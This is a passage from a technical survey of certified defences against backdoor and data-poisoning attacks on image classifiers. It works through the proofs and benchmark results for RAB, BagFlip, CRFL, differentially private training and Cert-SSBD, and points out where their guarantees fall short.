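The comparison set, however, still contains the attacker's labels. *RAB* defines a backdoored training set as one in which the attacker has added patterns to some images and changed their labels, and compares it with a set that has the same changed labels but no patterns. Both sets therefore include the roughly 450 mislabelled pictures in the running example. If an attacker changed labels without adding any pattern, the total trigger norm would be zero and every prediction with a clear winner would be certified, however much harm the labels did. Weber and colleagues state that a model may be vulnerable to an attacker who only flips labels, and they leave a joint defence to future work. Clean-label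 attacks avoid this problem because the comparison set is the original data.

The certified answer may also be wrong. If models trained without the red squares would have mistaken this frog for an aeroplane, the vote can return "aeroplane" with a valid certificate, even though the red squares did not cause the mistake. Certified accuracy therefore counts a test image only if the predicted label is correct and the certified radius is large enough.

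A large enough trigger on the test image can also work as an evasion attack, which *RAB*'s Gaussian bound doesn't rule out. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses a stricter definition of backdoor robustness. The frog with a red square must get the same label after poisoned training as the plain frog gets after clean training. According to the paper, some earlier certificates for backdoors do not cover such joint changes to the training set and the test image.

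The general theorem in *RAB* can cover a trigger in the test image if that image has its own independent noise. With Gaussian noise of the same strength everywhere, the test trigger adds one more term to the sum of squares. For a pattern in 500 training images and one test image, √500 becomes √501, so the certified length of the pattern falls by only 0.1% for the same vote. The noise that *RAB*'s algorithm adds to the test image doesn't qualify, because the model determines that noise, so it isn't independent of the training noise.

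The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, because the votes of a finite number of models only estimate the ideal vote. With α at 0.001, this chance is about 0.1% for a test image selected without knowledge of the models. An attacker who can study the finished models could search for an image on which their votes give a misleading estimate. Errors on different test images may also occur together, because all the images share the same models.

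To issue a certificate, the defender needs upper limits on the size of the trigger and the number of poisoned examples, as Weber and colleagues explain in the 2023 conference version. From the vote alone, the defender can calculate the total trigger norm that the vote would withstand, but not whether the actual attack was smaller. The defender must also control training, because the theorem does not apply if an attacker can interfere with the training run or supplies a finished model.

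### Why noise augmentation does not inherit the bound

For two reasons, the same certificate does not cover noise augmentation, even though this method adds the same Gaussian noise to the same images.

One reason is that it produces a single model, and so only one vote. At 99.9% confidence, one vote shows only that p_A is at least 0.001, which certifies nothing. It takes ten models that all agree to show that p_A is above one half, and even then the certified radius is almost zero.

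If a defender trained 1,000 models with noise augmentation and combined their predictions by vote, the certified radius would be smaller than in *RAB*, because augmentation draws new noise in every training pass, while *RAB* draws it only once per model. The calculation below follows from the Gaussian bound, but *RAB* does not state it.

Suppose training makes E passes, with independent noise each time. The finished model then depends on E noisy versions of every image, and one can treat them all as a single training set that is E times as large. Every version of a poisoned image contains the trigger. If the total trigger norm of the original set is T, the squared changes in the enlarged set add up to E × T², so the attacker's shift has length √E × T. The bound becomes √E × T < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), or

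T < (σ/(2√E))(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

For the same vote, the radius shrinks by a factor of √E, where E is the number of passes, so 100 passes cut it to a tenth. If σ is 0.5 and 1,000 models all agree, the largest total trigger norm that the vote can certify drops from 1.23 to 0.12. To restore the original radius, the defender would have to raise σ to 5, and that much noise would obscure the images.

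The loss reflects a real weakness of adding noise repeatedly. Averaging 100 noisy copies of a photograph reduces the noise to a tenth, and a trigger that was invisible in each copy may become easy to see. For Gaussian noise, the average also contains all the information the copies hold about the original picture. A certificate that holds for every training method must cover one that takes this average, so no proof can avoid the factor of √E without an assumption about how the model learns.

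Ordinary training doesn't explicitly average its images, and models trained with new noise in each pass may give the same prediction more often, which would raise p_A. Augmentation may therefore work much better in practice than this bound suggests, but only experiments can show whether it does.

A defender can combine the two methods without reducing the certified radius. The theorem covers any training procedure that starts from the noisy images, including a randomised one. The defender can add noise with standard deviation σ once, discard the originals, and then flip, crop or add more noise to the noisy images in every training pass. The extra noise adds no information about the original images, so the certificate still depends on the noise added first.

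## Proofs for flipped features, subsampled data, noisy weights and private training

The Gaussian certificate does not cover labels changed by the attacker or triggers in the test image. It also does not account for the number of clean images in the training set, and it requires hundreds of training runs. Other kinds of randomness can address some of these limitations. The proofs work in much the same way. They bound how far the attacker can shift the distribution of the noisy data or the noisy model, then check whether that shift could change the result.

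### Counting changed pixels and labels

Gaussian noise does not suit labels, because a label cannot change by a small amount. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) uses random flips instead. Each training pixel, training label and test-image pixel keeps its value with probability β and otherwise switches to one of the other possible values, all equally likely. The defender trains one classifier on each noisy dataset, runs it on a noisy copy of the test image, and counts the predictions as votes.

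The certificate is the total number of pixel values and labels that the attacker can change, by any amount, across the training set and the test image without changing the vote. Since the total includes changes to the test image, the certificate compares the vote on a triggered image after poisoned training with the vote on the plain image after clean training.

The majority that the defender needs rises steeply with the number of changes the attacker makes. Suppose that every pixel is black or white, there are two classes, and β is 0.9. If the attacker changes one pixel, its original value appears in 10% of the noisy datasets instead of 90%. A worst-case learner can base its answer on that pixel, and if more pixels are changed, it can combine the evidence from all of them. The table shows the share of the vote needed for each number of changes, and how many classifiers would all have to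 agree to prove that share with 99.9% confidence.

| Changes | Share of the vote needed | Unanimous classifiers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 121 |
| 2 | 99.4% | about 1,100 |
| 3 | 99.93% | about 10,070 |
| 4 | 99.992% | about 90,600 |

Wang and colleagues tested the method under these conditions on handwritten ones and sevens from MNIST. They used only 100 training images, a small two-layer network and 10,000 classifiers. Certified accuracy was 36% for up to two changes, and 10,000 classifiers are just too few to certify three. But a backdoor that changes a label needs at least three: one pixel in a training image, that image's label, and the same pixel in the test image. They concluded that the approach is feasible in theory but that existing smoothing methods have limited effectiveness against backdoors.

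### Labels alone, without sampling

A defender who randomises only the labels can avoid repeated training altogether. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* flips each label with probability q. For two classes and a winning share p, the vote cannot change if the attacker has altered at most r labels, where

r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q)))

The classifier is a linear regression on a fixed set of image features. Its output for a test image is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend only on the images, so the defender only has to calculate them once. Randomly flipping the labels turns this output into a sum of independent random terms. The Chernoff bound, a standard inequality, then gives an upper limit on the probability that the sum falls on the losing side.

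This method uses no sampling, so the limit on the losing share can be far smaller than any count of votes could establish. At q = 0.0001, for example, the formula certifies 23 changed labels only if the losing share is below about 10⁻¹⁸⁴.

The paper reports such a case for a set of 1,800 ImageNet photographs of dogs and fish. An attacker could flip an undefended classifier's prediction on more than 99% of test images by changing at most 23 labels. The defended classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% against the same number of changes. *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) reports a certified accuracy of 75% on the MNIST ones and sevens with 4% of the labels flipped, where an undefended network did worse than guessing. On CIFAR-10, which was harder, certified accuracy was 50% at 175 changed labels and fell to the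 level of guessing after 427, slightly fewer than the roughly 450 wrong labels in the red-square example.

The proof's weak point for backdoors is that it treats the images as fixed. A red square changes an image's features and therefore the weights in the sum. The formula has no term for a change to an image, although the paper suggests that the defence also works against clean-label attacks, because altering an image until it no longer fits its label is equivalent to altering the label. Combining this defence with the Gaussian one does not give a joint guarantee, because each certificate applies to a different vote.

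The features also have to come from a source that the changed labels cannot affect. The researchers learned the features for the ones and sevens from the other eight digits, and those for the dogs and fish from ImageNet with all dogs and fish removed.

### Small random bags

*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) combines flips with random subsampling. In one example, the trigger for a malware detector is a line of code that the attacker adds first to harmless training programs and later to malware.

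In *BagFlip*, each classifier trains on a "bag" of k examples drawn at random from the full set of n. If r of the n examples are poisoned, each draw picks one with probability r/n, so the number in the bag follows a binomial distribution. With k = 150 and a poisoning rate of 0.5%, a bag contains 0.75 poisoned examples on average, and only about one bag in 80,000 contains more than six. About 47% of bags contain none, so the attacker cannot affect the votes of the classifiers trained on them.

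This makes the certificate depend on the share of poisoned examples, whereas the Gaussian certificate depends on their number, so adding clean data helps the defender. The bags must still be large enough to train a useful classifier, and harder tasks need larger bags. Zhang and colleagues used bags of 100 for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. At a poisoning rate of 1%, 37% of bags of 100 contain no poisoned examples, compared with only about one in 23,000 bags of 1,000.

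The flips help with the bags that do contain poisoned examples. *BagFlip* randomly changes features in every example in the bag and in the test input, and it can flip labels too. The proof again uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which requires comparing how likely each possible noisy bag is with and without the attack. There are far too many possible bags to list, so Zhang and colleagues group them by two numbers:

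- c, the number of poisoned examples in the bag
- t, the number of features in which the noisy data differ from the clean versions, minus the number in which they differ from the poisoned versions

All the outcomes in a group have the same likelihood ratio, (γ/ρ)^t, where ρ is the probability that a feature keeps its value and γ is the probability that it switches to one particular other value. For black-and-white pixels with ρ = 0.8, the ratio falls by a factor of four each time t increases by one. The number of groups grows roughly as k² times the number of features, which is small enough for a computer to handle.

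Zhang and colleagues illustrate the next step with only four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability without the attack | Probability with the attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

Suppose the winning answer has a probability of p* = 0.95 without the attack. The worst-case learner gives this answer on outcomes in descending order of ratio, starting with those that the attack makes rarer. Outcome A accounts for 0.4 of the 0.95 but has a probability of only 0.1 under the attack. B and C account for another 0.5, which the attack leaves unchanged. The remaining 0.05 comes from D, which the attack makes four times as likely, so it becomes 0.2. The winning answer therefore keeps at least 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.8, or 80% of the vote, and the defender can certify it.

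The defender can save time by ignoring unlikely groups. Ignoring D means subtracting its full probability of 0.1 from p*, which leaves 0.85. A still contributes 0.1, and B and C contribute 0.45, for a total of 0.55. This bound is weaker but still a majority. *BagFlip* ignores bags with unusually many poisoned examples, which weakens the bound only slightly. On MNIST, this cut the time needed to prepare the certificates from 85 hours to 2 on one processor core. Training 1,000 classifiers took about 16 hours. Zhang and colleagues estimate that Wang and colleagues' method would need about 8,000 terabytes of memory for the full MNIST dataset.

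*BagFlip*'s certificate covers the trigger in the test input, as Wang and colleagues' does but the Gaussian one does not. It therefore also rules out an evasion attack in which the red square fools the classifier without a backdoor.

In return, the defender has to add noise to the test input and assume a limit on how many features the trigger changes. This limit suits a small patch, however bright, but not a faint pattern blended into the whole image. In Zhang and colleagues' main backdoor tests, the trigger changed only one feature, and even then the certified radius on full CIFAR-10 was almost zero. The defender also has to train a new set of classifiers after a fixed number of predictions, because each prediction carries a small chance of a wrong certificate.

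### Noise on the weights of a shared model

In federated learning, many parties, called clients, train a model together without sharing their data. In each round, a central server sends out the current model, each client trains it on its own examples, and the server averages the resulting updates. The server never sees the training images, so it cannot add noise to them. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) adds noise to the model's weights instead. After each round, the server scales the weights down if their overall length exceeds a limit ρ, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each weight. After the last round, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the finished model and takes a vote among them. The method needs only one training run.

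The proof follows one attack through training:

1. In a single round, the attacking clients train on images with a trigger and multiply their updates to gain influence. If the trigger is short, the averaged weights move only a little, and the noise makes the poisoned model hard to distinguish from the clean one.
2. From then on, every client trains on clean data. Each round multiplies the bound on the statistical difference between the two models by 2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1, which is always below 1.
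3. The vote cannot change if the remaining difference, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most −log(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²).

In the paper's MNIST setting, one of 20 clients is an attacker that puts a trigger on 5% of its images and multiplies its update by 10. If the clients have equal weight, σ is 0.01, and the vote splits 70% to 10%, the formula certifies triggers up to a length of about 1.3. If the attacker multiplies its update by 100 instead, the certified length drops to 0.13, still above the 0.1 length of the triggers in the paper's tests. The attacker chooses the multiplier, so the defender has to assume a limit on it.

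In theory, the certified radius grows without limit as more clean rounds follow the attack. Xie and colleagues found that the largest radius did not grow and blamed numerical problems. Exact arithmetic would hardly help, though, because in their MNIST setting ρ is at least 200 times σ, so the factor in step 2 differs from 1 by less than 10⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰. The factor would fall to 0.95 only if ρ were about 2σ. The model has 7,840 weights, so the noise vector would then be about 44 times as long as the weight vector.

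The proof also assumes that the training error is a convex function of the weights, which excludes ordinary neural networks. Xie and colleagues tested only logistic regression, a linear classifier. The general theorem can cover changed labels, but the sensitivity formula in their experiments assumes that labels stay the same, so the reported radii don't cover attacks that change labels.

*On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested the defence against a stronger attack called F3BA. Noise large enough to stop the attack in most rounds cut the shared model's accuracy on its main task by nearly half.

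### Limiting the influence of each example

Training is differentially private if replacing any single training example changes the probability of any given result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy and usually requires more noise. A common weaker version also allows a small extra probability δ.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used this to bound the effect of poisoning. Altering k examples amounts to k single replacements, each of which can multiply the probability by at most e^ε, so the total factor is at most e^(kε).

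Suppose that, after clean training, a model has a 1% chance of labelling a picture of a horse as an aeroplane. With ε = 0.1, one poisoned example can raise this chance to at most 1.1%, and ten can raise it to at most 2.7%. With 40 the limit is 55%, and with 47 or more the bound no longer rules out a 100% chance. To keep the limit below 50% against the 500 red squares, ε would have to be under 0.008. The bound weakens quickly because it assumes that every poisoned example does as much damage as the privacy guarantee allows and that the effects multiply. With the weaker version of privacy, fewer poisoned examples are enough to make the bound useless.

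Private training has two advantages over the voting methods. It covers any change to an example, including its label, and it requires only one trained model. But its guarantee concerns probabilities over the random noise in training, so it does not certify a particular prediction of the finished model. The guarantee also compares predictions on the same test image, so by itself it does not cover a trigger added to that image.

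Ma and colleagues also built attacks on two kinds of private learner. These attacks worked once they altered enough examples, but did less damage than the bound allows. Privacy may protect better than the theory predicts, or stronger attacks may exist.

### Mixed images with Laplacian noise

In *DP-InstaHide*, the privacy comes from the training images. The defender averages k randomly chosen images, a technique called mixup, and adds Laplacian noise of scale σ to the result. Laplacian noise produces large values more often than Gaussian noise does. In an average of k images, the attacker's change to one of them shrinks to 1/k of its size, so less noise is enough to hide it. For T mixed images, the theorem gives

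ε ≤ T/(kσ)

The exact value is smaller, because any given image appears in only a fraction k/n of the mixtures.

This guarantee rules out nothing in practice at the noise levels in the paper. For 50,000 mixtures of four images, with σ = 16/255, the exact formula gives an ε of about 210, which allows a single poisoned example to multiply the attacker's chances by e²¹⁰. Each further pass with new mixtures adds the same amount to ε. The theorem also leaves out the mixed labels, and it requires the pixel differences between any two images to add up to at most 1, while those between two CIFAR-10 images can add up to 3,072.

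The experiments were more encouraging, although the main one did not involve a backdoor. The attacker altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255, to make a ResNet-18 misclassify one chosen test image that had no trigger. Mixing four images held the attack to a 5% success rate, but an adaptive attacker reached 55%. MaxUp, which makes several altered copies of each image and trains on the one with the highest error, also held the ordinary attack to 5% and limited the adaptive one to 20%. With Laplacian noise of scale 16/255 added to MaxUp, the adaptive attack failed completely.

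This is good evidence that noise can add to the protection from augmentation, but the test was small. If it used 20 trials, as the paper's comparison of augmentations did, an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to about 14%. The noise was also as large as the biggest change the attacker could make to any pixel value, whereas a bright red square changes pixels by far more.

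The paper's tests with patch triggers used mixing without added noise. With a patch on 10% of the images in the target class, mixup reduced attack success from 46% to 24%, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, reduced it to 7%. With a patch on every image in the class, mixup did not help, while CutMix reduced attack success from 98% to 14%.

### Private training and a noisy test image together

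*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* gives a more recent certificate that avoids much of the loss from multiplying single-example bounds. It applies to DP-SGD, the standard form of private training, which draws a random batch at each step, caps the influence of each example and adds Gaussian noise to the total. The proof analyses all the poisoned examples together, so it can use the fact that a random batch, like one of *BagFlip*'s bags, rarely contains many of them.

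It also replaces the single value of ε with a curve that gives the smallest possible δ for every ε. This curve contains the same information as the error rates in the general smoothing theorem, and a computer can combine the curves for different kinds of noise. The defender can therefore add Gaussian noise to the test image and get one certificate for both parts of a backdoor attack. The certificate covers a limited number of training examples that the attacker adds or removes, and a trigger of limited length in the test image.

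The paper's CIFAR-10 models train on batches averaging 128 images, with noise three times the cap on each example's gradient. For eight passes over the data, the paper's Gaussian approximation implies that a vote of 99% to 1% would survive adding or removing 48 images. Altering an image counts as one removal and one addition, so the vote would survive 24 altered images out of 50,000. If the test image also contains a trigger whose length equals the standard deviation of the noise added to that image, the limit falls only from 48 to 44.

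The framework also works without private training. The defender can split the training data into 100 separate parts and train one classifier on each, so that each poisoned example affects only one vote. The defender then adds noise to the test image as before.

The paper also identifies an error in a 2023 certificate for private training, which did not account for how the effect of poisoned examples grows with their number. Like voting, the new certificate takes a lot of computation, because the defender has to train many private models to estimate p_A and p_B. These models all start from a network already trained on ImageNet. The certificate covers only the data added after that, so the defender has to trust the original network.

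## How much robustness the certificates prove in benchmarks

The size of a certificate depends on how strongly the models in the vote agree, which can only be measured by experiment. In the published benchmarks, the certificates cover only very faint triggers or triggers that change a single number, and the best results come from tasks with only two classes. None of the certificates comes close to covering a visible patch on hundreds of images.

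### RAB against faint triggers

Weber and colleagues tested *RAB* by fine-tuning already trained models on a small subset of the dataset that included the poisoned images. This subset was 0.1% of the training set for MNIST (60 images) and CIFAR-10 (50 images), and 1% for ImageNette. The vote combined 1,000 models, or 200 for ImageNette. The noise level σ was 0.5 for MNIST and 0.2 for the other two datasets. The triggers were one pixel, four pixels, or a random pattern blended into the whole image, each with a length of 0.1.

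The test used only triggered images on which the attack had succeeded against an undefended model, so that model scores 0% by design. The ranges below cover the three triggers.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, *RAB* | Triggered images classified correctly | Certified accuracy | Best filtering defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93% | 93% | 40–41% | 23–24% | 57–64% |
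| CIFAR-10 | 59–61% | 57% | 43% | 24–25% | 28–31% |
| ImageNette | 93–95% | 92% | 30–39% | 9–16% | 46–54% |

On CIFAR-10, the vote was right on 43% of the triggered images and certified about 24%. On the other 19%, the vote was right but its majority was too small to certify. The last column shows the best result from three defences that try to find and delete poisoned examples but offer no guarantee. *RAB* beat all three on CIFAR-10 and lost to the best of them on MNIST and ImageNette.

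Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is low even without a defence, probably because there are only 50 images to learn from. The certificate also covers only the fine-tuning images, so the defender has to trust the original weights.

The K-nearest-neighbour version did best on a table of email statistics used for spam detection, where it certified 33–42% of the successfully attacked inputs. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 it certified less than 2%.

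Weber and colleagues do not say how many poisoned images these results cover. Their appendix gives poisoning rates of 2% and 10%, but for a separate experiment with privately trained models. A unanimous two-class vote of 1,000 models certifies a total trigger norm of at most 2.46σ, or 0.49 at σ = 0.2, so the results can cover at most 24 images if the trigger has norm 0.1. The true number may be lower. The certification algorithm divides the radius by √r, where r is the number of poisoned images, but the paper's formula for certified accuracy does not. If the results follow the formula, they hold for a single poisoned image.

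A change of length 0.1 is also very small. If it is spread evenly over four colour pixels, each value changes by 0.029, or about 7 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Over a whole CIFAR-10 image, each value changes by less than half a step.

Triggers this faint are not very effective to begin with. In the appendix experiment, a one-pixel trigger of length 0.1 on 2% of the CIFAR-10 images had an attack success rate of 14%. A trigger of length 1 on 10% of the images reached 96%. The appendix lists certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 only up to a radius of 0.5, which is too small to cover the stronger trigger in even one image.

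### How far away a visible patch is

Turning a 3 × 3 patch of pixels from black to white changes 27 colour values by 1 each, so the patch's norm is √27, or 5.2. That is 52 times the norm of the triggers in *RAB*'s tests. If the attacker puts the patch on 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the total trigger norm is 5.2 × √500, or 116.

If all 1,000 models agreed, σ would have to be about 47. The red square, a smaller change, needed a σ of about 29, which is already too much noise for a model to learn from.

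At σ = 0.2, the same unanimous vote certifies robustness to a patch on 500 images only if the patch changes each of the 27 values by at most 0.0042, about one brightness step out of 255.

Restricting the attacker to a few images helps, but even in a single training image, the white patch's length is more than ten times the maximum that the vote can certify at σ = 0.2.

### BagFlip on two-class tasks

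*BagFlip* trains each model on a small random bag of examples and randomly flips pixel values. It does much better than *RAB* when the trigger changes only one value per image. Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on two simple tasks, telling zeros from ones in MNIST and aeroplanes from birds in CIFAR-10. The attacker could change one value in each poisoned image by any amount. They took *RAB*'s figures from Weber and colleagues' paper. The table shows certified accuracy when each value stays the same with probability 0.7.

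| Task | Poisoning rate | *RAB* | *BagFlip* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros and ones | 1.5% | 0% | 96% |
| Zeros and ones | 3% | 0% | 92% |
| Aeroplanes and birds | 0.1% | 0% | 35% |
| Aeroplanes and birds | 0.2% | 0% | 29% |

Clean accuracy was nearly the same for the two methods, at 99.5% and 100% for the digits and 72% and 73% for the photographs.

The Gaussian bound would lead us to expect the zeros in *RAB*. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 training images of aeroplanes and birds, so a poisoning rate of 0.1% means ten images. If the trigger changes one value in each image by 1, the total trigger norm is 3.2, more than six times the largest radius possible at σ = 0.2.

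*BagFlip* also did better than the earlier defence by Wang and colleagues, which flips pixels and labels without using bags. On MNIST images of ones and sevens, where the attacker could make one change per example, *BagFlip* certified 60% of test images at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, while the earlier method certified none.

These results do not carry over to harder tasks. The certified radius against backdoors was almost zero on EMBER, a dataset for detecting malware, and on the full ten-class CIFAR-10. Much of the difficulty comes from the trigger in the test input, which the certificate has to cover in addition to changes in the training data. When the attacker could alter training examples but not the test input, *BagFlip* certified 57% of the EMBER test set at a poisoning rate of 0.2%.

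The white patch cannot be certified here either. Suppose each value is black or white, the noise leaves it unchanged with probability 0.8, and no training image is poisoned. By the same Neyman–Pearson argument that *BagFlip* uses, a test trigger that changes 27 values can overturn the vote unless fewer than about one vote in 100 billion goes to another answer, and sampling cannot establish a majority that large.

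### Larger reported radii with Cert-SSBD

*RAB* adds the same amount of noise to every image. Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cert-SSBD* that this is wasteful, because images close to the boundary between two classes tolerate little noise, while those far from it could take more, which would give them a larger certified radius. Of the 2,000 triggered CIFAR-10 images they measured, most were within 0.3 of the boundary, but a considerable number were much further away.

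Their method gives each image its own noise level:

1. Start every training image at a common level, such as σ = 0.25. Then adjust each image's level by gradient ascent, which changes it in small steps towards a larger estimated radius.
2. Add noise to each training image at its own level and train a model. Repeat this with new noise for each model in the vote.
3. Choose a noise level for the test image in the same way. Scale each model's stored noise pattern by it, add the pattern to the image, and count the votes.
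4. Calculate the radius from *RAB*'s formula, using the test image's noise level as σ.
5. Compare the region within this radius of the test image with the regions stored for earlier test images. If it overlaps one that has a different label, shrink it or change the new label.

Qiao and colleagues compared the method with *RAB*, using triggers of length 0.1 on 10% of the MNIST images and 5% of the images in the other datasets. These are their results for triggered test images in the one-pixel attack.

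| Dataset | Method | Average radius | Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 | Certified accuracy at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | *RAB* | 0.69 | 46.1% | 45.9% |
| MNIST | *Cert-SSBD* | 0.84 | 46.2% | 46.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | *RAB* | 0.32 | 30.4% | 8.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | *Cert-SSBD* | 0.33 | 34.7% | 3.5% |
| ImageNette | *RAB* | 0.27 | 30.3% | 8.2% |
| ImageNette | *Cert-SSBD* | 0.36 | 38.1% | 16.6% |

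The gain is clear on ImageNette but close to zero on CIFAR-10, where *RAB* does better at the larger radius. Each percentage is the best result from several starting noise levels, with the level chosen separately for each radius. A real defender has to choose one level in advance, so they would do somewhat worse with either method.

### Why the figures for RAB disagree

For one-pixel triggers on CIFAR-10, Weber and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 24% for *RAB*, Qiao and colleagues report 39% at a radius of 0.25, and Zhang and colleagues report 0% in their comparison with *BagFlip*. The three figures measure different things. Weber and colleagues count only images on which the attack had already succeeded, and compare the radius with a trigger of length 0.1. Qiao and colleagues count all triggered test images, including those already in the attacker's target class. Zhang and colleagues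 allow a much stronger trigger.

The two papers also use "empirical robust accuracy" differently. Weber and colleagues use it for accuracy on the successfully attacked images, which is 43% on CIFAR-10. Qiao and colleagues use it for accuracy on clean images, which is 88% for *RAB* at radius zero.

Including the target class matters a lot when there are few classes, and the MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures in *Cert-SSBD* appear to come from two-class tasks. Nearly all the MNIST percentages are multiples of 1/2,115, and the MNIST test set contains 2,115 zeros and ones. Zeros make up 980 of these, or 46.3%. The main attack aims to make the models answer "0", and both methods have a certified accuracy of about 46.3% against it at radius zero. A vote that gave the attacker's answer for every triggered image would score the same, so these figures are not evidence that either method suppressed the backdoor.

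A successful attack would not contradict the certificates, because the attacks tested were larger than the certificates cover. MNIST has about 12,700 training images of zeros and ones. If the models trained on all of them, adding a trigger of length 0.1 to 10% of the images gives a total norm of about 3.6, while the certified accuracy of both methods falls to zero by a radius of 2. For two CIFAR-10 classes at a 5% poisoning rate, the total norm is 2.2, also beyond any radius that either method certified.

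Qiao and colleagues also tried an attack designed to beat their defence. It poisons the training images closest to test images near the boundary. With the one-pixel trigger, accuracy on triggered MNIST images was 90% under this attack and 46% under the ordinary one. Because this attack was weaker than the ordinary one, the test gives little evidence of what a capable adaptive attacker could do.

### The gap in Cert-SSBD's proof

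Even for smaller attacks, the proof does not support *Cert-SSBD*'s radii. *RAB*'s formula contains σ because σ is the strength of the noise that hides the triggers in the training images. *Cert-SSBD* replaces σ with the noise level of the test image, which does not affect how well the triggers are hidden.

Suppose 99% of the models answer "frog" whether the noise pattern on the test image has a level of 0.25 or 0.5. *Cert-SSBD*'s formula gives a radius of 0.58 at the lower level and 1.16 at the higher one. Both cases use the same models, trained on the same noisy images, so the protection against training triggers cannot have doubled.

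The error enters when the proof compares the noisy training sets with and without triggers. It first gives each training image its own noise level but then uses a single level for all of them. If the levels σᵢ differ but are fixed in advance, dividing each image's change by its own noise level gives the correct condition:

√(Σ‖δᵢ‖²/σᵢ²) < ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Triggers on images with little noise then count for more, and an attacker who can predict the levels will choose those images.

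In the main experiments, the training noise levels are updated with only one gradient step at a learning rate of 0.0001, so they probably stay close to *RAB*'s. The levels for test images are updated with 100 steps. Much of the reported gain over *RAB* may therefore come from the σ in the formula, which rises from 0.25 to 0.31 in one of the paper's examples.

Another problem is that *Cert-SSBD* sets the training noise levels from the poisoned images, and might have set different levels without the triggers. The distributions of noisy training sets with and without triggers would then differ in width as well as position, but the Gaussian bound accounts only for a difference in position.

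In *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) worked out what a difference in width does when the noise is added to test images. The worst-case classifier then separates the two clouds of noisy points with a sphere instead of a flat boundary, because points from the wider cloud lie further from its centre. In a space with many dimensions, the length of a random noise vector hardly varies, so even a slight difference in width makes the clouds easy to tell apart.

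For a single CIFAR-10 image and a majority of 99.9%, no certificate is possible if the noise level at the attacked image is below 95.3% of the level at the original, however close together the two images are. With a constant noise level (σ) of 0.5, the same majority certifies a radius of more than 1.

A training set has far more dimensions than one image, so the limit is much tighter. Suppose that removing the triggers lowered the noise level of all 500 poisoned images by the same proportion and changed nothing else. By Súkeník and colleagues' formula, a drop of about 0.2% would rule out a certificate for a majority of 99.3%, the most that 1,000 unanimous votes can prove. Qiao and colleagues give no limit on how much the noise levels could change.

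The rule for stored regions prevents two nearby test images from having overlapping regions with different labels, but it does not repair the proof. A backdoor certificate covers changes to the training set, and its radius does not describe a region around the test image. The paper argues that shrinking a region is always safe, which is true only if the original region was valid. In the experiments, no regions with different labels overlapped, so the rule never changed a result.

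Several papers on defences against evasion attacks similarly chose the best noise level for each test image and then applied the ordinary formula. Súkeník and colleagues showed that this was invalid. One group tried to fix the problem by assigning noise levels to regions, but Súkeník and colleagues found problems with that too. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that such schemes made the classifier's answers depend on the order in which the inputs arrived. *Cert-SSBD*'s rule has the same weakness, because an earlier test image can change the label of a later one.

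Súkeník and colleagues also built a valid version, in which the noise level changes very slowly from one image to the next. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST it gave somewhat larger radii than constant noise at σ = 0.12 and 0.25, but generally did worse at 0.5. They concluded that varying the noise by input has limited potential.

Different noise levels for different training images could still be useful if the defender chose them without looking at the suspect data, because the condition with separate σᵢ would then hold. But the defender could not tailor the noise to each suspect image, which was the purpose of the method.

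### What the vote costs to compute

Training the models takes most of the computing time. Zhang and colleagues trained 1,000 MNIST models in 16 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly a minute per model. Qiao and colleagues report much shorter times on a Tesla V100, an older data-centre processor. In their tests, *RAB* took 1.6 seconds per model for MNIST, 7.2 for CIFAR-10 and 32 for ImageNette. At those rates, training the full collections of models would take about 27 minutes, 2 hours and 1.8 hours, respectively.

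These times are short because the tasks and networks are small. With ResNet-101, a deeper network, one CIFAR-10 model took 32 seconds with *Cert-SSBD*, so 1,000 would take about 9 hours. If a model took an hour to train, 1,000 runs on the same processor would take about six weeks.

*Cert-SSBD* adds less than 2% to the training time of each model. Choosing the noise levels takes about 49 extra minutes for the ImageNette training set with 100 steps per image. Certifying the ImageNette test set took 35 minutes, compared with 13 for *RAB*. Comparing the stored regions took 22 minutes, nearly all of the difference.

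The defender also has to store every model and run them all for each prediction. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so 1,000 copies take up about 44 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. The K-nearest-neighbour version of *RAB* avoids this and certifies one input in about 2.5 seconds.

Using more models helps little. Even if 100,000 models all gave the same prediction, a certificate against the white patch on 500 images would still require a σ of about 30.

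## Theorems on what noise cannot do, and on models trained by someone else

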